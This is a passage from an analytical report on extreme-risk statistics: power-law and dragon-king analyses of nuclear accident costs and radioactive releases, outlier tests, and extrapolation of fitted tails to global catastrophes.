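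Counting the accidents as costly as Fukushima gives a rough check on the models. The preprint's 13,900 reactor-years since 1980 equal about 36 years of operation by a fleet of 388 reactors, and one such accident happened in that time. A 95% confidence interval based on one event puts the return period between about 6 and 1,400 years. All the models' estimates fall within this range, so we can't determine which is right from this count alone. The models' narrower ranges come from assuming that smaller accidents lie on the same curve.

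### Expected cost per year

To get a finite expected loss, the preprint uses three upper limits on the cost of an accident: one, ten and a hundred times the cost of Fukushima. About one accident a year exceeds the threshold, so the mean cost per accident roughly equals the expected loss per year.

| Largest possible accident | Single power law | Two-part tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $166 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
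| $1.66 trillion | $4.0 billion | $5.4 billion |
| $16.6 trillion | $11.3 billion | $20.5 billion |

The two models' labels seem to be swapped in the preprint's table. The preprint's formula for a single power law gives the figures listed there for the two-part tail, and the table in this report follows the formula.

Annual losses vary widely around these averages. With the two-part tail, their standard deviation is about $8 billion for the lowest limit and $350 billion for the highest.

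The highest limit is conceivable. Wheatley and colleagues note that New York and Zurich are both fairly close to a nuclear plant, and suggest that losses could reach tens of trillions if such a city became uninhabitable. At that limit, about 90% of the expected loss comes from accidents larger than any that has happened, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed limit and the shape of the curve beyond the data.

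The estimate from the lowest limit is probably too low. The four costliest accidents since 1980 cost $216 billion over 35 years, or about $6 billion a year, which is four times the model's average. The model's average is lower because it is based on a Fukushima-scale accident happening once every 75 years or more, while the record includes one in 35 years.

Wheatley and colleagues compare the yearly loss only loosely to the price of a new plant. In the preprint and the 2017 article, that price is within one standard error of the mean. The summary describes the average yearly cost as "around the cost" of a new plant, but a large plant costs several times the mean of 1.5 billion dollars. Supporting the summary's stronger wording would require a higher limit or a broader definition of cost. The 2018 database uses a broader definition, and its total of 724 to 1,284 billion dollars is roughly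 12 to 21 billion a year since the late 1950s.

Hofert and Wüthrich point out that if the mean loss is infinite, no finite premium could pay for unlimited cover. Insurers avoid this problem by capping what they pay, which leaves the rest to the state. Hofert and Wüthrich conclude that safety work should concentrate on limiting the consequences of accidents, because making accidents less frequent would not make the mean loss finite.

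### Engineering estimates against the record

Nuclear engineers normally estimate accident risk with probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). They start with initiating events, such as a burst pipe, and follow each one through branching sequences in which safety systems work or fail. They add up the probabilities of the sequences that end in damage. Level 1 gives the frequency of core damage, level 2 the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity, and level 3 the harm to people and the environment. Most countries require levels 1 and 2, but level 3 studies are rare.

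According to Sornette and colleagues, assessments of light-water reactors, the most common type, usually put the frequency of core damage at 10^−4 to 10^−5 per reactor-year and that of large releases about ten times lower. Up to 2011, there were three core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or five if each of the three melted cores at Fukushima is counted separately.

At the higher frequency of 10^−4, the expected number of accidents is 1 to 1.5. Three or more would then happen by chance about 8% to 19% of the time, so the record is consistent with that frequency. At 10^−5, the chance of three or more is at most about 1 in 2,000. Large releases are harder to reconcile with the assessments. At a frequency of 10^−5, the expected number is 0.1 to 0.15, but there have been at least two, and the probability of two or more is 1% or less.

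Sornette and colleagues caution that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because Chernobyl had a different type of reactor. Without it, the record has two accidents, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, both at light-water reactors, and only Fukushima led to a large release.

They therefore also compared costs, and found that PSA underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Hofert and Wüthrich found a similar gap. They estimated a yearly probability of about 3 × 10^−5 that an average plant causes a loss above $10 billion, which is 300 times the probability of about 10^−7 estimated in an assessment of the Swiss plant at Mühleberg.

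Part of this gap may come from differences between the things being compared. Mühleberg could have been safer than the average plant, and the curve that Sornette and colleagues used for PSA dates from the 1970s. Sovacool's costs also include lost production and damage to the plant, while a level 3 assessment covers the consequences of a release. Three Mile Island, for example, cost billions of dollars even though it released almost no radioactive material.

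The preprint reports a more basic reply from PSA specialists, who consider the method sound. They say the gap exists only for observers who overlook how narrow most assessments are. Many cover only normal operation or only failures that start inside the plant. An assessment limited to internal failures excludes by design the tsunami that hit Fukushima. Chernobyl exploded during a test at low power, so a study of normal operation would have left it out.

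This defence of the method is reasonable, but it implies that the resulting numbers don't measure the total risk. It also doesn't explain every miss, since Three Mile Island began with equipment failures inside the plant. No one can prove that a list of accident sequences is complete, and Wheatley and colleagues cite American data for 2000 to 2010 in which 30% of the significant precursors were missing from the plants' own assessments.

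A broader assessment would also have to cover reactors that are not at full power. They accounted for 26% of the plant events with possible consequences for the core in the 2018 database. Sornette and colleagues add that probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) usually assumes a good safety culture and treats each reactor on its own. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled several reactors at once.

Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, ran the precursors in a large open database through their own generic PSA models and attributed 95% of the risk to exogenous factors. If that is right, an assessment limited to internal causes would understate the risk by a factor of 20. This would explain much of the gap between PSA estimates and the accident record, though not a factor of 100 or 300.

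Ayoub and Sornette also calculate that new designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years of operation of the world's fleet. The preprint's estimate is one per 75 to 123 years, so this would cut their frequency by a factor of 2.4 to 4. Removing 95% of the risk would cut it by a factor of 20, so Ayoub and Sornette presumably don't expect new designs to eliminate exogenous causes entirely. Their precursor severities also follow a power law with dragon-kings at the top, but the precursors include near misses as well as accidents, so an exponent fitted to their severities can't replace one fitted to costs.

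The 2018 paper cites a companion analysis of precursors, by the same group, which found that core-damage frequency had fallen over time. The companion estimate for recent years is close to those in current assessments, so the gap between assessments and the historical record of core damage may have narrowed, at least for reactors that operators have kept up to date.

### Old reactors, learning and data quality

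Critics of the cost fits object that the accidents happened mostly at old designs. Wheatley and colleagues accept that their results describe the current fleet, which consists largely of second-generation light-water reactors. They left out newer designs because these have too little operating experience for statistics. In a University of Sussex news release, they add that the older reactors will probably keep running for years, since regulators have been extending their licences, and that the fleet's risk will remain while they run. This answers the objection for a forecast of the next few decades, but it doesn't justify applying the fitted rate to a country that builds only new reactors.

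A deeper objection is that the industry learns. After each major accident, engineers fix the weakness that caused it, so the next one happens at a different kind of plant. Wheatley and colleagues give several examples:

- The loss of control at EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho, in the 1950s led to a rule that a reactor's power must tend to fall when it rises too far.
- The Windscale fire of 1957 in Britain helped establish multiple barriers against releases.
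- Three Mile Island led to full-scale simulators of individual control rooms and new emergency instructions.
- Fukushima is pushing designers to ensure that a reactor can stay cool for long periods without AC power.

Insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their clients learn from past ones. The preprint makes this point in reply to experts who conclude that nuclear risk is unknowable because there is no fixed system to collect statistics on. Analysts can also test for changes instead of assuming there are none. Wheatley and colleagues compared accident costs in 1980–1989 with those in 1990–2014, and a KS test gave a p-value of 0.98. Learning therefore seems to have made accidents rarer after Chernobyl without visibly changing how costly they become, though with 59 accidents in total the test would miss a moderate change in the tail.

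The data end in 2014 and are not presented as a measure of how the reforms after Fukushima affected risk. The years since then help little in judging whether the largest accidents have become rarer. Even if the return period were still 75 years, there would be an 82% chance of going 15 years without another accident as costly as Fukushima. An improvement would show much sooner in the frequency of accidents above 20 million dollars, because the model gives about 17 of them in 15 years. But a drop in their frequency would not rule out another accident as costly as Fukushima, since they had also become rarer after Chernobyl, before Fukushima happened.

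Sornette and colleagues warn that Sovacool's list is not reliable enough to support policy recommendations. All the Asian accidents that Hofert and Wüthrich counted happened in India or Japan, which seems unlikely to reflect the whole continent, so they regard their probabilities as lower bounds. The 2016 summary also describes its analysis as conservative because some accidents are missing.

That argument holds for the total number of accidents but is weaker for the largest ones. If the list is missing half of the accidents between 20 million and 1.1 billion dollars, adding them would nearly double the overall rate but also nearly halve the share above 1.1 billion, so the frequency of an accident as costly as Fukushima would stay the same under the two-part tail. Its return period depends on the number of accidents above 1.1 billion dollars, which is small, and on their costs, and the team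 revised those figures the most between 2015 and 2018.

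## Cascading failures and outliers beyond the fitted tail

The return periods for an accident like Fukushima are all calculated on the assumption that the largest accidents follow the same distribution as the smaller ones. This is reasonable if every accident grows by the same process and a few grow for longer. Sornette and colleagues describe such a process, which produces a power law. But Sornette has also argued that some disasters are amplified by a mechanism that is absent from small accidents. If so, fitting the tail to small accidents makes the largest look rarer than they are.

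### A cascade that produces a power law

In the model, an accident starts with some initial damage and then either stops or gets worse. It goes on to the next stage with probability β, and each new stage adds Λ times as much damage as the one before. Suppose half of all accidents stop at each stage (β = 0.5) and each stage adds twice as much damage as the last (Λ = 2). An accident twice as large is then about half as likely, which is a power law with α = 1. More generally, an accident gets through n stages with probability β^n, and by then its damage has grown roughly in proportion to Λ^n. Eliminating n gives

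α = |ln β| / ln Λ

This holds only if Λ is above 1. If Λ is 1, every stage adds the same damage and the tail is exponential. If Λ is below 1, each stage adds less than the last, and the total can't exceed a fixed limit. For Λ = 0.9, the limit is nine times the initial damage.

The product βΛ is the ratio of the damage an accident is expected to add at its next stage to the damage it added at the last one. If βΛ is above 1, the expected added damage grows from stage to stage. This condition is equivalent to α being below 1, so the mean loss is then infinite.

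Λ can also vary from stage to stage. Suppose the added damage usually stays level but doubles at one stage in 20, so the average factor is 1.05. These occasional jumps make the tail heavier than steady growth at the same average does. With β = 0.90, the exponent is about 1.7, compared with 2.2 for a constant factor of 1.05.

### Fitting the cascade to reactor accidents

Sornette and colleagues fitted the model to two curves of nuclear losses, one from engineering risk studies of the 1970s and the other from Sovacool's list of 99 accidents.

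| Curve | β | Λ | βΛ | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering studies | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.945 | 2.2 |
| Accident record | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.045 | 0.54 |

Far out in the tail, a thousandfold increase in accident size reduces the probability by a factor of about 40 with the record's exponent and about 3 million with the engineering exponent.

Sornette and colleagues stress that β and Λ are each only about 5% higher in the fit to the record than in the other fit, yet α is only a quarter as large. Making only one of these changes would halve α, to about 1.1. They attribute this sensitivity to β being close to 1, the value at which a cascade never stops. They suspect that β is so high because people optimize the systems they design and run.

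This is partly right, because an analyst who slightly overrates every safety barrier makes the same error at each stage, and the errors compound. But calling the difference "5%" understates it. The probability that an accident stops at a given stage halves, from 10% to 5%, and the average number of further stages rises from 9 to 19. The 5% figure also depends on what counts as a stage. If we merge every ten stages into one, β becomes 0.35 for the engineering curve and 0.60 for the record, while both values of α stay the same.

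The model's stages don't correspond to anything in a real plant, either. With Λ = 1.10, an accident needs almost 50 stages to reach a thousand times its initial damage, whereas Sornette and colleagues count seven safety barriers in a typical plant. Countless pairs of β and Λ give the same α, so the model can match almost any power law, and a good match is no evidence that accidents grow this way. The exponent for the accident record is also uncertain, since the 95% intervals for β and Λ allow values of α from about 0.3 to 0.8. A direct fit to the same record gave 0.7.

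The model seems more useful for understanding the effects of safety measures. Preventing initial failures makes accidents less frequent but does not change α, whereas stopping accidents that have already begun lowers β and so raises α. In Sovacool's list, the accident rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, with no detectable change in the distribution of losses. Sornette and colleagues infer that the industry got better at preventing accidents but not much better at containing them. With Λ at 1.10, raising the share of accidents that stop at each stage from 5% to a little over 9% would make the mean loss finite.

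### Other explanations for a power law

Physicists often explain power laws by self-organized criticality, an idea that Per Bak and colleagues introduced in 1987. The standard example is a sandpile that steepens as grains fall on it one at a time, until its slope is barely stable. From then on, a single grain can set off an avalanche of any size, and the pile keeps returning to this critical state by itself. Large and small avalanches start the same way, so an avalanche's final size can't be predicted from how it starts.

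But industrial accidents happen in designed systems, and Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* shows that design can also produce a power law. Their model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid. Sparks land more often in some areas than in others, and a fire burns every tree connected to the one the spark hits. The designer leaves some squares empty as firebreaks, placing them so that as many trees as possible survive on average.

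The best design puts most firebreaks where sparks are common, which divides those areas into small patches. Areas where sparks are rare get few firebreaks and remain in large patches. Most fires are therefore small, but a rare spark in a large patch burns a large part of the forest. Fire sizes follow a power law, even though the distribution of sparks falls off as quickly as a bell curve.

A well-designed forest keeps trees on more than 90% of its squares, far more than a random one can, but it is vulnerable to changes its designer didn't plan for. A one-square gap in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. Neither change makes much difference to a random forest.

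The result also depends on what the designer wants. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* solves the forest model exactly and shows that when the designer is especially keen to avoid huge fires, the power law disappears and disastrous fires become much rarer.

A sandpile model and a forest model optimized against expected fires can produce the same power law, and Carlson and Doyle warn that a power law alone is no sign of criticality. The sandpile's exponent doesn't depend on which grain starts the avalanche, so it is reasonable to extrapolate up to the size of the pile. Extrapolation is less reliable for the forest because its exponent reflects the hazards its designer expected and can change abruptly when those hazards change. Reactors are probably closer to the forest. At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled several reactors that had multiple defences against failures inside the plant.

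### What a dragon-king is

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) defines dragon-kings as meaningful outliers that coexist with a power law. "King" refers to monarchs whose fortunes are far larger than the distribution of their subjects' wealth would predict, and "dragon" to an animal unlike any other. Sornette wants to keep outliers, which statisticians often discard as errors, because they may reveal a mechanism that the smaller events don't show.

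A dragon-king has to be too large for the fitted curve and have a different cause from the other events, but an outlier test can only assess its size.

The clearest evidence comes from systems in which researchers can control the cause. In one experiment that Sornette describes, 9 rats received a low dose of a drug that causes seizures by strengthening the connections between neurons, and the energies of their seizures followed a power law. Another 19 rats received the highest dose they could tolerate. Their seizure energies also followed a power law over part of the range, but with an excess of very large seizures.

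In Sornette's general explanation, many natural systems consist of units that slowly build up stress and then release it. Releases spread irregularly and their sizes follow a power law when the units are dissimilar or only weakly connected, but similar and strongly connected units tend to release together. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) describes simulations of blocks connected by springs and sliding over a surface. With stiff springs, slips that involve the whole system are much more common than extrapolation from smaller slips would predict.

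Real earthquakes are a disputed case. Some researchers find more large earthquakes on individual faults than expected from a power law fitted to the smaller ones. Others reply that the excess disappears when they analyse the whole region and is an artifact of dividing the map into separate faults.

In the cascade model, a dragon-king would appear if β rose once the damage passed a certain level, perhaps because staff had to abandon the control room. With Λ at 1.10, raising β from 0.95 to 0.99 above that level lowers α there from 0.54 to 0.11. If β rose to 1, every accident that passed that level would keep growing up to the physical limit, forming a cluster at the top of the record. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in nuclear accidents, which may become uncontrollable beyond a certain point.

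### Testing for outliers

If sizes follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, so outlier tests usually work with logarithms. *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) describes one widely used test. The analyst ranks the events from largest to smallest and measures the gap between each logarithm and the next one down. The largest event's gap is multiplied by one, the second-largest event's gap by two, and so on. Under a power law, the weighted gaps all have the same expected value. To test for r outliers among n events, the analyst divides the average of the top r weighted gaps by the average of the rest. If there are no outliers, this ratio follows an F distribution with 2r and 2(n − r) degrees of freedom.

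In the ten invented losses used earlier to illustrate tail fitting, the largest is 6,000 million dollars, 12 times the second largest, which is 500 million. The test gives a p-value of about 0.22, so a power law would produce a gap this wide fairly often. With only ten events, the test can detect only enormous outliers. For a p-value below 0.05, the largest loss would have to exceed 104,000 million dollars, more than 200 times the second largest.

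Outliers can hide one another, which statisticians call masking. Suppose the two largest losses were 100,000 million and 104,000 million. A test for a single outlier gives a p-value of 0.99 because the two are so close, whereas a test for two outliers gives 0.013.

The opposite error is swamping, in which a real outlier makes an ordinary event look like an outlier too. If the two largest losses were 500 million and 1,000,000 million, a test for two outliers would give a p-value of 0.035 and flag both, although the 500 million loss fits well with the eight smaller losses.

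An analyst who doesn't know the number of outliers can test the events one at a time. An inward test starts with the largest event and moves to smaller ones until one isn't classed as an outlier, so masking can end it at the first step. An outward test starts lower, for example with the fifth-largest event, leaving out the four larger ones, and then moves up. This avoids most masking, but each of the several tests needs a stricter standard to keep false alarms rare.

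Wheatley and Sornette compared the methods on simulated data at a 10% false-alarm rate. For samples of 15 events with three clustered outliers, the inward test detected outliers in 4% of samples, the outward test in about 42%, and a mixture model in 93%. The mixture model fits an exponential curve to the logarithms of the ordinary events and a bell curve to those of the cluster, and the analyst tests whether adding the bell curve significantly improves the fit.

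All these tests assume that the ordinary events follow a power law. Wheatley and Sornette also simulated samples of 30 events with a somewhat heavier tail and no outliers. A standard check did not detect the misfit about half the time, and the outlier tests then falsely detected outliers in 30% to 50% of samples.

Whether an event counts as an outlier can also depend on which events researchers use to fit the curve. Janczura and Weron (2011), in *Black swans or dragon kings?*, used a different test on insurance claims from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. They found no outliers when they fitted a power law only to the largest claims, with even Hurricane Andrew and the attacks of 11 September 2001 falling within the expected range. But the two largest claims were outliers when they fitted it to all the claims.

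Runs of losses on the stock market also showed this pattern. Most of the largest tenth stood out from a curve fitted to the whole record, but the largest tenth had no outliers when examined on its own. Sornette and Ouillon reply that this is to be expected, because the largest tenth must be a separate population. That may be true, but a tenth of all events looks more like a bend in the curve than a set of exceptional events. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, a 2013 review, also finds the evidence for dragon-kings inconclusive in several cases, because such events are rare and hard to tell apart from ordinary large ones.

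### The nuclear evidence

The strongest evidence for nuclear dragon-kings comes from radioactive releases. Wheatley and colleagues measured these on the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, on which each unit means a tenfold increase in the radioactivity released. Fifteen accidents had a magnitude above 3.5. Four of them cluster between 7 and 8: Chernobyl (8.0), Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima (7.5) and Kyshtym (7.3), where a tank of Soviet nuclear waste exploded in 1957. The next-highest magnitude on their list of the costliest accidents is 5.2, for Rocky Flats.

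Wheatley and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the magnitudes, counting the top four as large but ignoring their exact sizes. The published exponent of 0.72 applies to magnitudes, which are base-10 logarithms. For the released radioactivity, α is about 0.31, so a release ten times larger is about half as likely.

This tail is so heavy that the largest of 15 releases would typically have a magnitude of around 8, so the largest observed release isn't surprising. The number of large releases and the gap below them do stand out. There were four releases of magnitude 7.3 or more, where the curve predicts about one, and none between 5.2 and 7.3, where it predicts three or four.

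The mixture model fits significantly better than the exponential alone (p = 0.04). It gives each of the four largest releases at least a 94% probability of belonging to the cluster, and the others a probability close to zero.

Costs give weaker evidence of outliers than releases do. Fukushima, Chernobyl and Tsuruga look like outliers among the accidents after 1980, but Pisarenko and Sornette's test gives p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11. Wheatley and Sornette got lower p-values when they kept only the costliest 19 accidents or fewer. The mixture test, which supported outliers among the releases, gave p-values of 0.96 and 0.18 in two of their cost samples. Which accidents look like outliers also depends on the accounting, because Tsuruga is no longer near the top in the 2018 revision of the costs.

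### How strong the evidence is

The result for releases depends on the threshold and the test. Wheatley and Sornette reanalysed the same magnitudes for the top 15 and the top 20.

| Test | p-value, top 15 | p-value, top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Outward | 0.015 (significant if below 0.03) | 0.67 |
| Pisarenko and Sornette | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Inward | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Some of the disagreement is expected, since the inward test is bad at finding clusters. Wheatley and Sornette also argue that including the five smaller releases bends the curve, which weakens the tests. This is fair, but the conclusion then rests on 15 events. For those top 15, the two papers report the same fitted mixture parameters but different p-values, 0.04 and 0.01.

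Neither p-value is reliable, because the usual formula doesn't work for mixtures. Wheatley and colleagues cite a theorem by Samuel Wilks, which gives the distribution of the likelihood ratio in large samples when the simpler model is true. The theorem assumes that the true parameters lie inside their permitted range and that the data can identify them. Both assumptions fail if there is no cluster, because the cluster's weight is then zero, which is the edge of its range, and its average and spread have no meaning. *Detecting SNPs with interactive effects on a quantitative trait* (2018), a genetics paper, discusses the same problem and concludes that the distribution is unknown.

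*Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) describes the usual remedy, a simulation that Geoffrey McLachlan proposed in 1987. The analyst draws many artificial samples from the fitted model without a cluster, fits both models to each sample, and counts how often adding the cluster improves the fit at least as much as it does in the real data. With 15 events, this would take very little computing time. In Wheatley and Sornette's own simulations, the mixture test at a nominal 10% level raised false alarms in 14% to 16% of samples without outliers, so the correct p-value is probably higher than the published ones.

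The p-value is also not adjusted for choices made after seeing the data. Wheatley and colleagues chose a bell curve because the four points form a cluster, and they could have picked other thresholds, other numbers of outliers or another measure of harm. Even if there were no outliers, five independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.04 or less about 18% of the time. The alternatives here overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 4%.

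The gap in the magnitudes might also just reflect missing data. Only 33 of the 174 accidents have a magnitude, and a few medium-sized releases among the other 141 would fill it.

Three Mile Island is perhaps the biggest problem. It belongs to the cluster only because of its doubtful magnitude of 7.9, which conflicts with the small release that Sornette and colleagues describe. Wheatley and Sornette suggested that the accident cost much less than Fukushima because there was little property nearby, but the plant is only about 16 km from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania's capital. A simpler explanation is that the magnitude is wrong, or that it mostly reflects gases that did little harm.

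Leaving out Three Mile Island considerably weakens the case for a separate population. A rough recalculation from the published estimates, using Wilks's formula, raises the p-value from about 0.015 to 0.07, and the formula understates the p-value. The remaining three releases would still look unusual, but they are too few to establish a separate population.

There is also no agreed mechanism. Chernobyl exploded during a test, Fukushima lost its cooling after a tsunami, and Kyshtym wasn't a reactor accident. All three could still share a threshold beyond which nobody could stop the release. This seems quite plausible for reactors, because a damaged core keeps producing heat, but it would have to be shown from the course of the accidents. For now, nuclear dragon-kings are a reasonable hypothesis with weak statistical support.

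### What dragon-kings do to extrapolation

Suppose a share q of the accidents above the threshold u run away, and the rest follow a power law. The survival function is then

P(X ≥ x) = (1 − q)(x/u)^−α + q·G(x)

where G(x) is the probability that a runaway accident reaches size x. Ordinary accidents tell us α, but they contain no information about G. They limit q only in the sense that runaways can't be very common if a long record contains none.

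Suppose that α = 1 and that 1% of accidents run away, each reaching at least 10,000 times the threshold. A tail fitted to the ordinary accidents gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for an accident of that size, but the true probability is about 1 in 100. A record of 100 accidents has a 37% chance of containing no runaways, in which case the power law would probably pass every test. From such a record, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of accidents run away, so the true probability could be 300 times the fitted one.

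Dragon-kings can greatly raise the cost of the worst years while hardly affecting the others. At 0.003 nuclear accidents per reactor-year, accident costs would exceed about 6 billion dollars in one year in 20 under both the single power law and the two-part tail of Wheatley and colleagues. In one year in 100, they would exceed 116 billion dollars under the single power law and 332 billion under the two-part tail. Decades of ordinary losses would be consistent with either model.

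Including suspected dragon-kings in a single fit doesn't solve this problem. They lower the exponent for the whole curve, from about 0.31 to 0.26 in the release data, and the curve then fits neither group well. Raising the threshold until only the runaways remain would be sound in principle, but it would leave only four releases, and the standard error of α would be about half the estimate. Wheatley and Sornette warn that analysts can't rely on the usual theorems of extreme value theory when a separate group of events is in the far tail.

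The error can be large for epidemics. Wheatley and Sornette fitted a power law with α = 1.05 to 168 epidemics since 1960 that each killed at least 300 people. Under that fit, an epidemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza pandemic, which they put at 50 million deaths, would happen about once in 100,000 years. They attribute the pandemic's size to troop movements that spread the virus between continents and to wartime governments that suppressed the news and did little to stop the disease. A record of ordinary outbreaks would not show these factors. The source database also leaves out some pandemics and counts others only country by country, so part of the gap between the fit and the 1918 pandemic comes from how its compilers defined an event.

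## Extending a fitted tail to a global catastrophe

An analyst who has a threshold, a frequency and an exponent can use a simple formula to calculate the probability of a disaster of any size. The formula gives a probability for both an accident slightly deadlier than Bhopal and one that kills a tenth of humanity, but the industrial record shows that the second estimate depends mostly on assumptions about the curve.

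### 800 million deaths from 85 accidents

Trujillo counted 85 industrial accidents with at least 20 deaths in 94 years and fitted an α of 0.93. The extension to 800 million deaths goes as follows:

- Accidents with at least 20 deaths: 85/94 = 0.90 a year.
- Ratio of 800 million to the threshold: 40 million.
- Share of accidents that large: (40 million)^−0.93 = 8.5 × 10^−8.
- Annual probability: 0.90 × 8.5 × 10^−8, or about 8 × 10^−8.

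That is once in 13 million years.

Uncertainty in the frequency has little effect on this result. The frequency's standard error is about 11%, and if the compilers missed half of the accidents of every size, the result would double. The exponent matters far more because the calculation applies it over 7.6 orders of magnitude. Changing α by one standard error, 0.10, changes the result by a factor of 10^0.76, or almost 6. Changing it by two standard errors in either direction gives a range from 2 × 10^−9 to 3 × 10^−6.

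Even this range may be too narrow. Trujillo prints a σ of 0.191 next to the exponent without explaining it, whereas the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.10. If 0.191 is the standard error, the range runs from 1 × 10^−10 to 6 × 10^−5. Halving the standard error would take another 280 years of accidents at the recorded rate.

### Lognormal alternatives

All of these figures assume a power law. Trujillo also reports a median of 40 deaths and a mean of 147, which are enough to fit a rough lognormal. If the number of deaths beyond the first 20 is lognormal, with a median of 20 and a mean of 127, about 1.3% of accidents would kill more than ten times the overall mean, compared with the roughly 1% that Trujillo found. Under this lognormal, the annual probability of 800 million deaths drops to 4 × 10^−20.

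A different lognormal, which uses only the part of the curve above 20 deaths, gives 3 × 10^−11. To match the same median and mean, it has to be so wide that it is nearly a power law over the range of the data.

| Curve | Accidents as deadly as Bhopal expected in 94 years | Annual probability of 800 million deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, α = 0.73 | 1.9 | 3 × 10^−6 |
| Power law, α = 0.93 | 0.65 | 8 × 10^−8 |
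| Power law, α = 1.13 | 0.23 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| Lognormal above 20 deaths | 0.27 | 3 × 10^−11 |
| Lognormal for deaths beyond the first 20 | 0.27 | 4 × 10^−20 |
| Any of these with an upper limit below 800 million | About the same | 0 |

One disaster on the scale of Bhopal occurred in those 94 years, which is compatible with every row. The two lognormals give almost the same expected number of disasters on that scale, but their estimates for a global catastrophe differ by a factor of nearly a billion.

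### What sets the upper limit

Trujillo asks whether there is a physical limit to the damage an industrial accident can do, but doesn't estimate one. An estimate has to be based on how such accidents kill people.

The amount of toxic or explosive material on site is one limit on how many people an accident at a chemical plant can kill. The Bhopal leak released roughly 40 tonnes of gas. If deaths rose in proportion to the amount released, killing 800 million people would take more than 8 million tonnes. This assumption understates the amount needed, because a larger cloud soon drifts past the edge of the city to where fewer people live.

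The number of people within reach is another constraint. The largest metropolitan areas have around 40 million inhabitants, so an accident would have to kill everyone in about 20 of them to cause a global catastrophe. Trujillo points out that people are moving into megacities close to hazardous industry, so a given leak could kill more people even if the plants stay the same.

A limit on the deaths one site can cause doesn't rule out a global catastrophe if several sites can fail together. Suppose no plant can kill more than a million people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of its worst possible accident. If plants fail independently, the probability that 800 particular plants all have their worst accident in the same year is 10^−2400. But a war might damage hundreds of plants at once, and then the relevant probability is that of the war, about which a record of single accidents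 provides no information.

*On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes the same problem in reinsurance. Each contract caps what the reinsurer pays, but a reinsurer with many contracts on one source of risk can lose far more than any single cap. The paper also lists hazards with firmer limits, including earthquakes, whose energy bounds their harm, and the losses of a firm, which can't exceed its capitalization.

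Some hazards spread by themselves, so the amount initially released doesn't limit the harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that chickenpox can infect more than 95% of a population and that the Western Abenaki, a people of north-eastern North America, lost 98% of their population after European diseases arrived. No known disease combines worldwide reach with that lethality, and remote communities and genetic resistance would protect some people. Still, the upper limit on deaths from an epidemic seems to be close to the whole population, while the limit for a chemical leak is almost certainly far below 800 million.

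An analyst who is unsure about the limit can multiply the power-law estimate by the probability that no limit rules out an event that large. If that probability is 1%, the estimate falls from 8 × 10^−8 to 8 × 10^−10. For a gas leak at a single plant, even 1% seems much too high, so the product is effectively zero. The data on the 85 accidents don't help in choosing this probability.

### Cirillo and Taleb's transformation

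Cirillo and Taleb built their method for fitting a tail that ends at the world's population around one formula. If y is the number of deaths, L the smallest event included and H the upper limit, they replace y with

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

The transformed value z is close to the death toll when the toll is small and grows without limit as the toll approaches H. With H at 8 billion, 80 million deaths become 80.4 million, 800 million become 843 million, 4 billion become 5.5 billion, and 7.92 billion become 37 billion. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to z and then converts the results back into deaths.

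Cirillo and Taleb applied this to 565 armed conflicts since the first century AD, with death tolls scaled up to the world population of 2015. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths on that scale, ξ is 1.59, which makes α about 0.63. Without the transformation the estimate is almost the same, because no war on their list killed more than 19% of humanity. The transformation makes a difference only when the fitted tail is converted back to death tolls, where it replaces an infinite mean with one of 37 million deaths per conflict, about twice the average in the record. If H is 9 billion instead of 7.2 billion, the mean rises only to 40 million.

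The historical data are rough, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the fit on 100,000 samples, each with up to a tenth of the conflicts above a threshold of 25,000 deaths randomly removed. In more than 99% of these samples, ξ stayed above 1, so the mean would still be infinite without a limit. This is good evidence that missing wars don't create the heavy tail, but we learn little from it about the region near H, where there are no wars to remove. Even the 19% comes from China's Three Kingdoms period, which they date from 184 to 280, and they warn that long conflicts like this are partly labels that historians have put on many separate events.

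Taleb and Cirillo compare their formula with two simpler ways of imposing a limit. Truncation cuts the curve off at H and spreads the missing probability over the smaller sizes. An absorbing barrier counts every event that would have exceeded H as having size H. The table gives annual probabilities under all three methods for the industrial example, with H at 8 billion.

| Method | At least 800 million deaths | Fewer than 5,000 survivors |
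| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | 7 × 10^−8 | 5 × 10^−15 |
| Absorbing barrier | 8 × 10^−8 | 9 × 10^−9 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 7 × 10^−8 | 8 × 10^−10 |

The choice makes very little difference for a global catastrophe, but for extinction, truncation and the barrier give estimates that differ by a factor of more than a million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer their own formula because it avoids an abrupt drop at H. That is a reasonable mathematical preference, but it isn't evidence about who would survive.

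### Hanson on social collapse

Hanson's extension centers on the chance of survival. He starts from a power law for war deaths with α = 0.41 and compares two rules for what happens as the death toll approaches the total population T. A disaster's strength S is the number of people it would kill if the power law had no limit, and D is the number it actually kills.

With a hard cutoff, D equals S until everyone is dead. This assumes that people differ little in their ability to survive. With a soft cutoff,

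1/D = 1/S + 1/T

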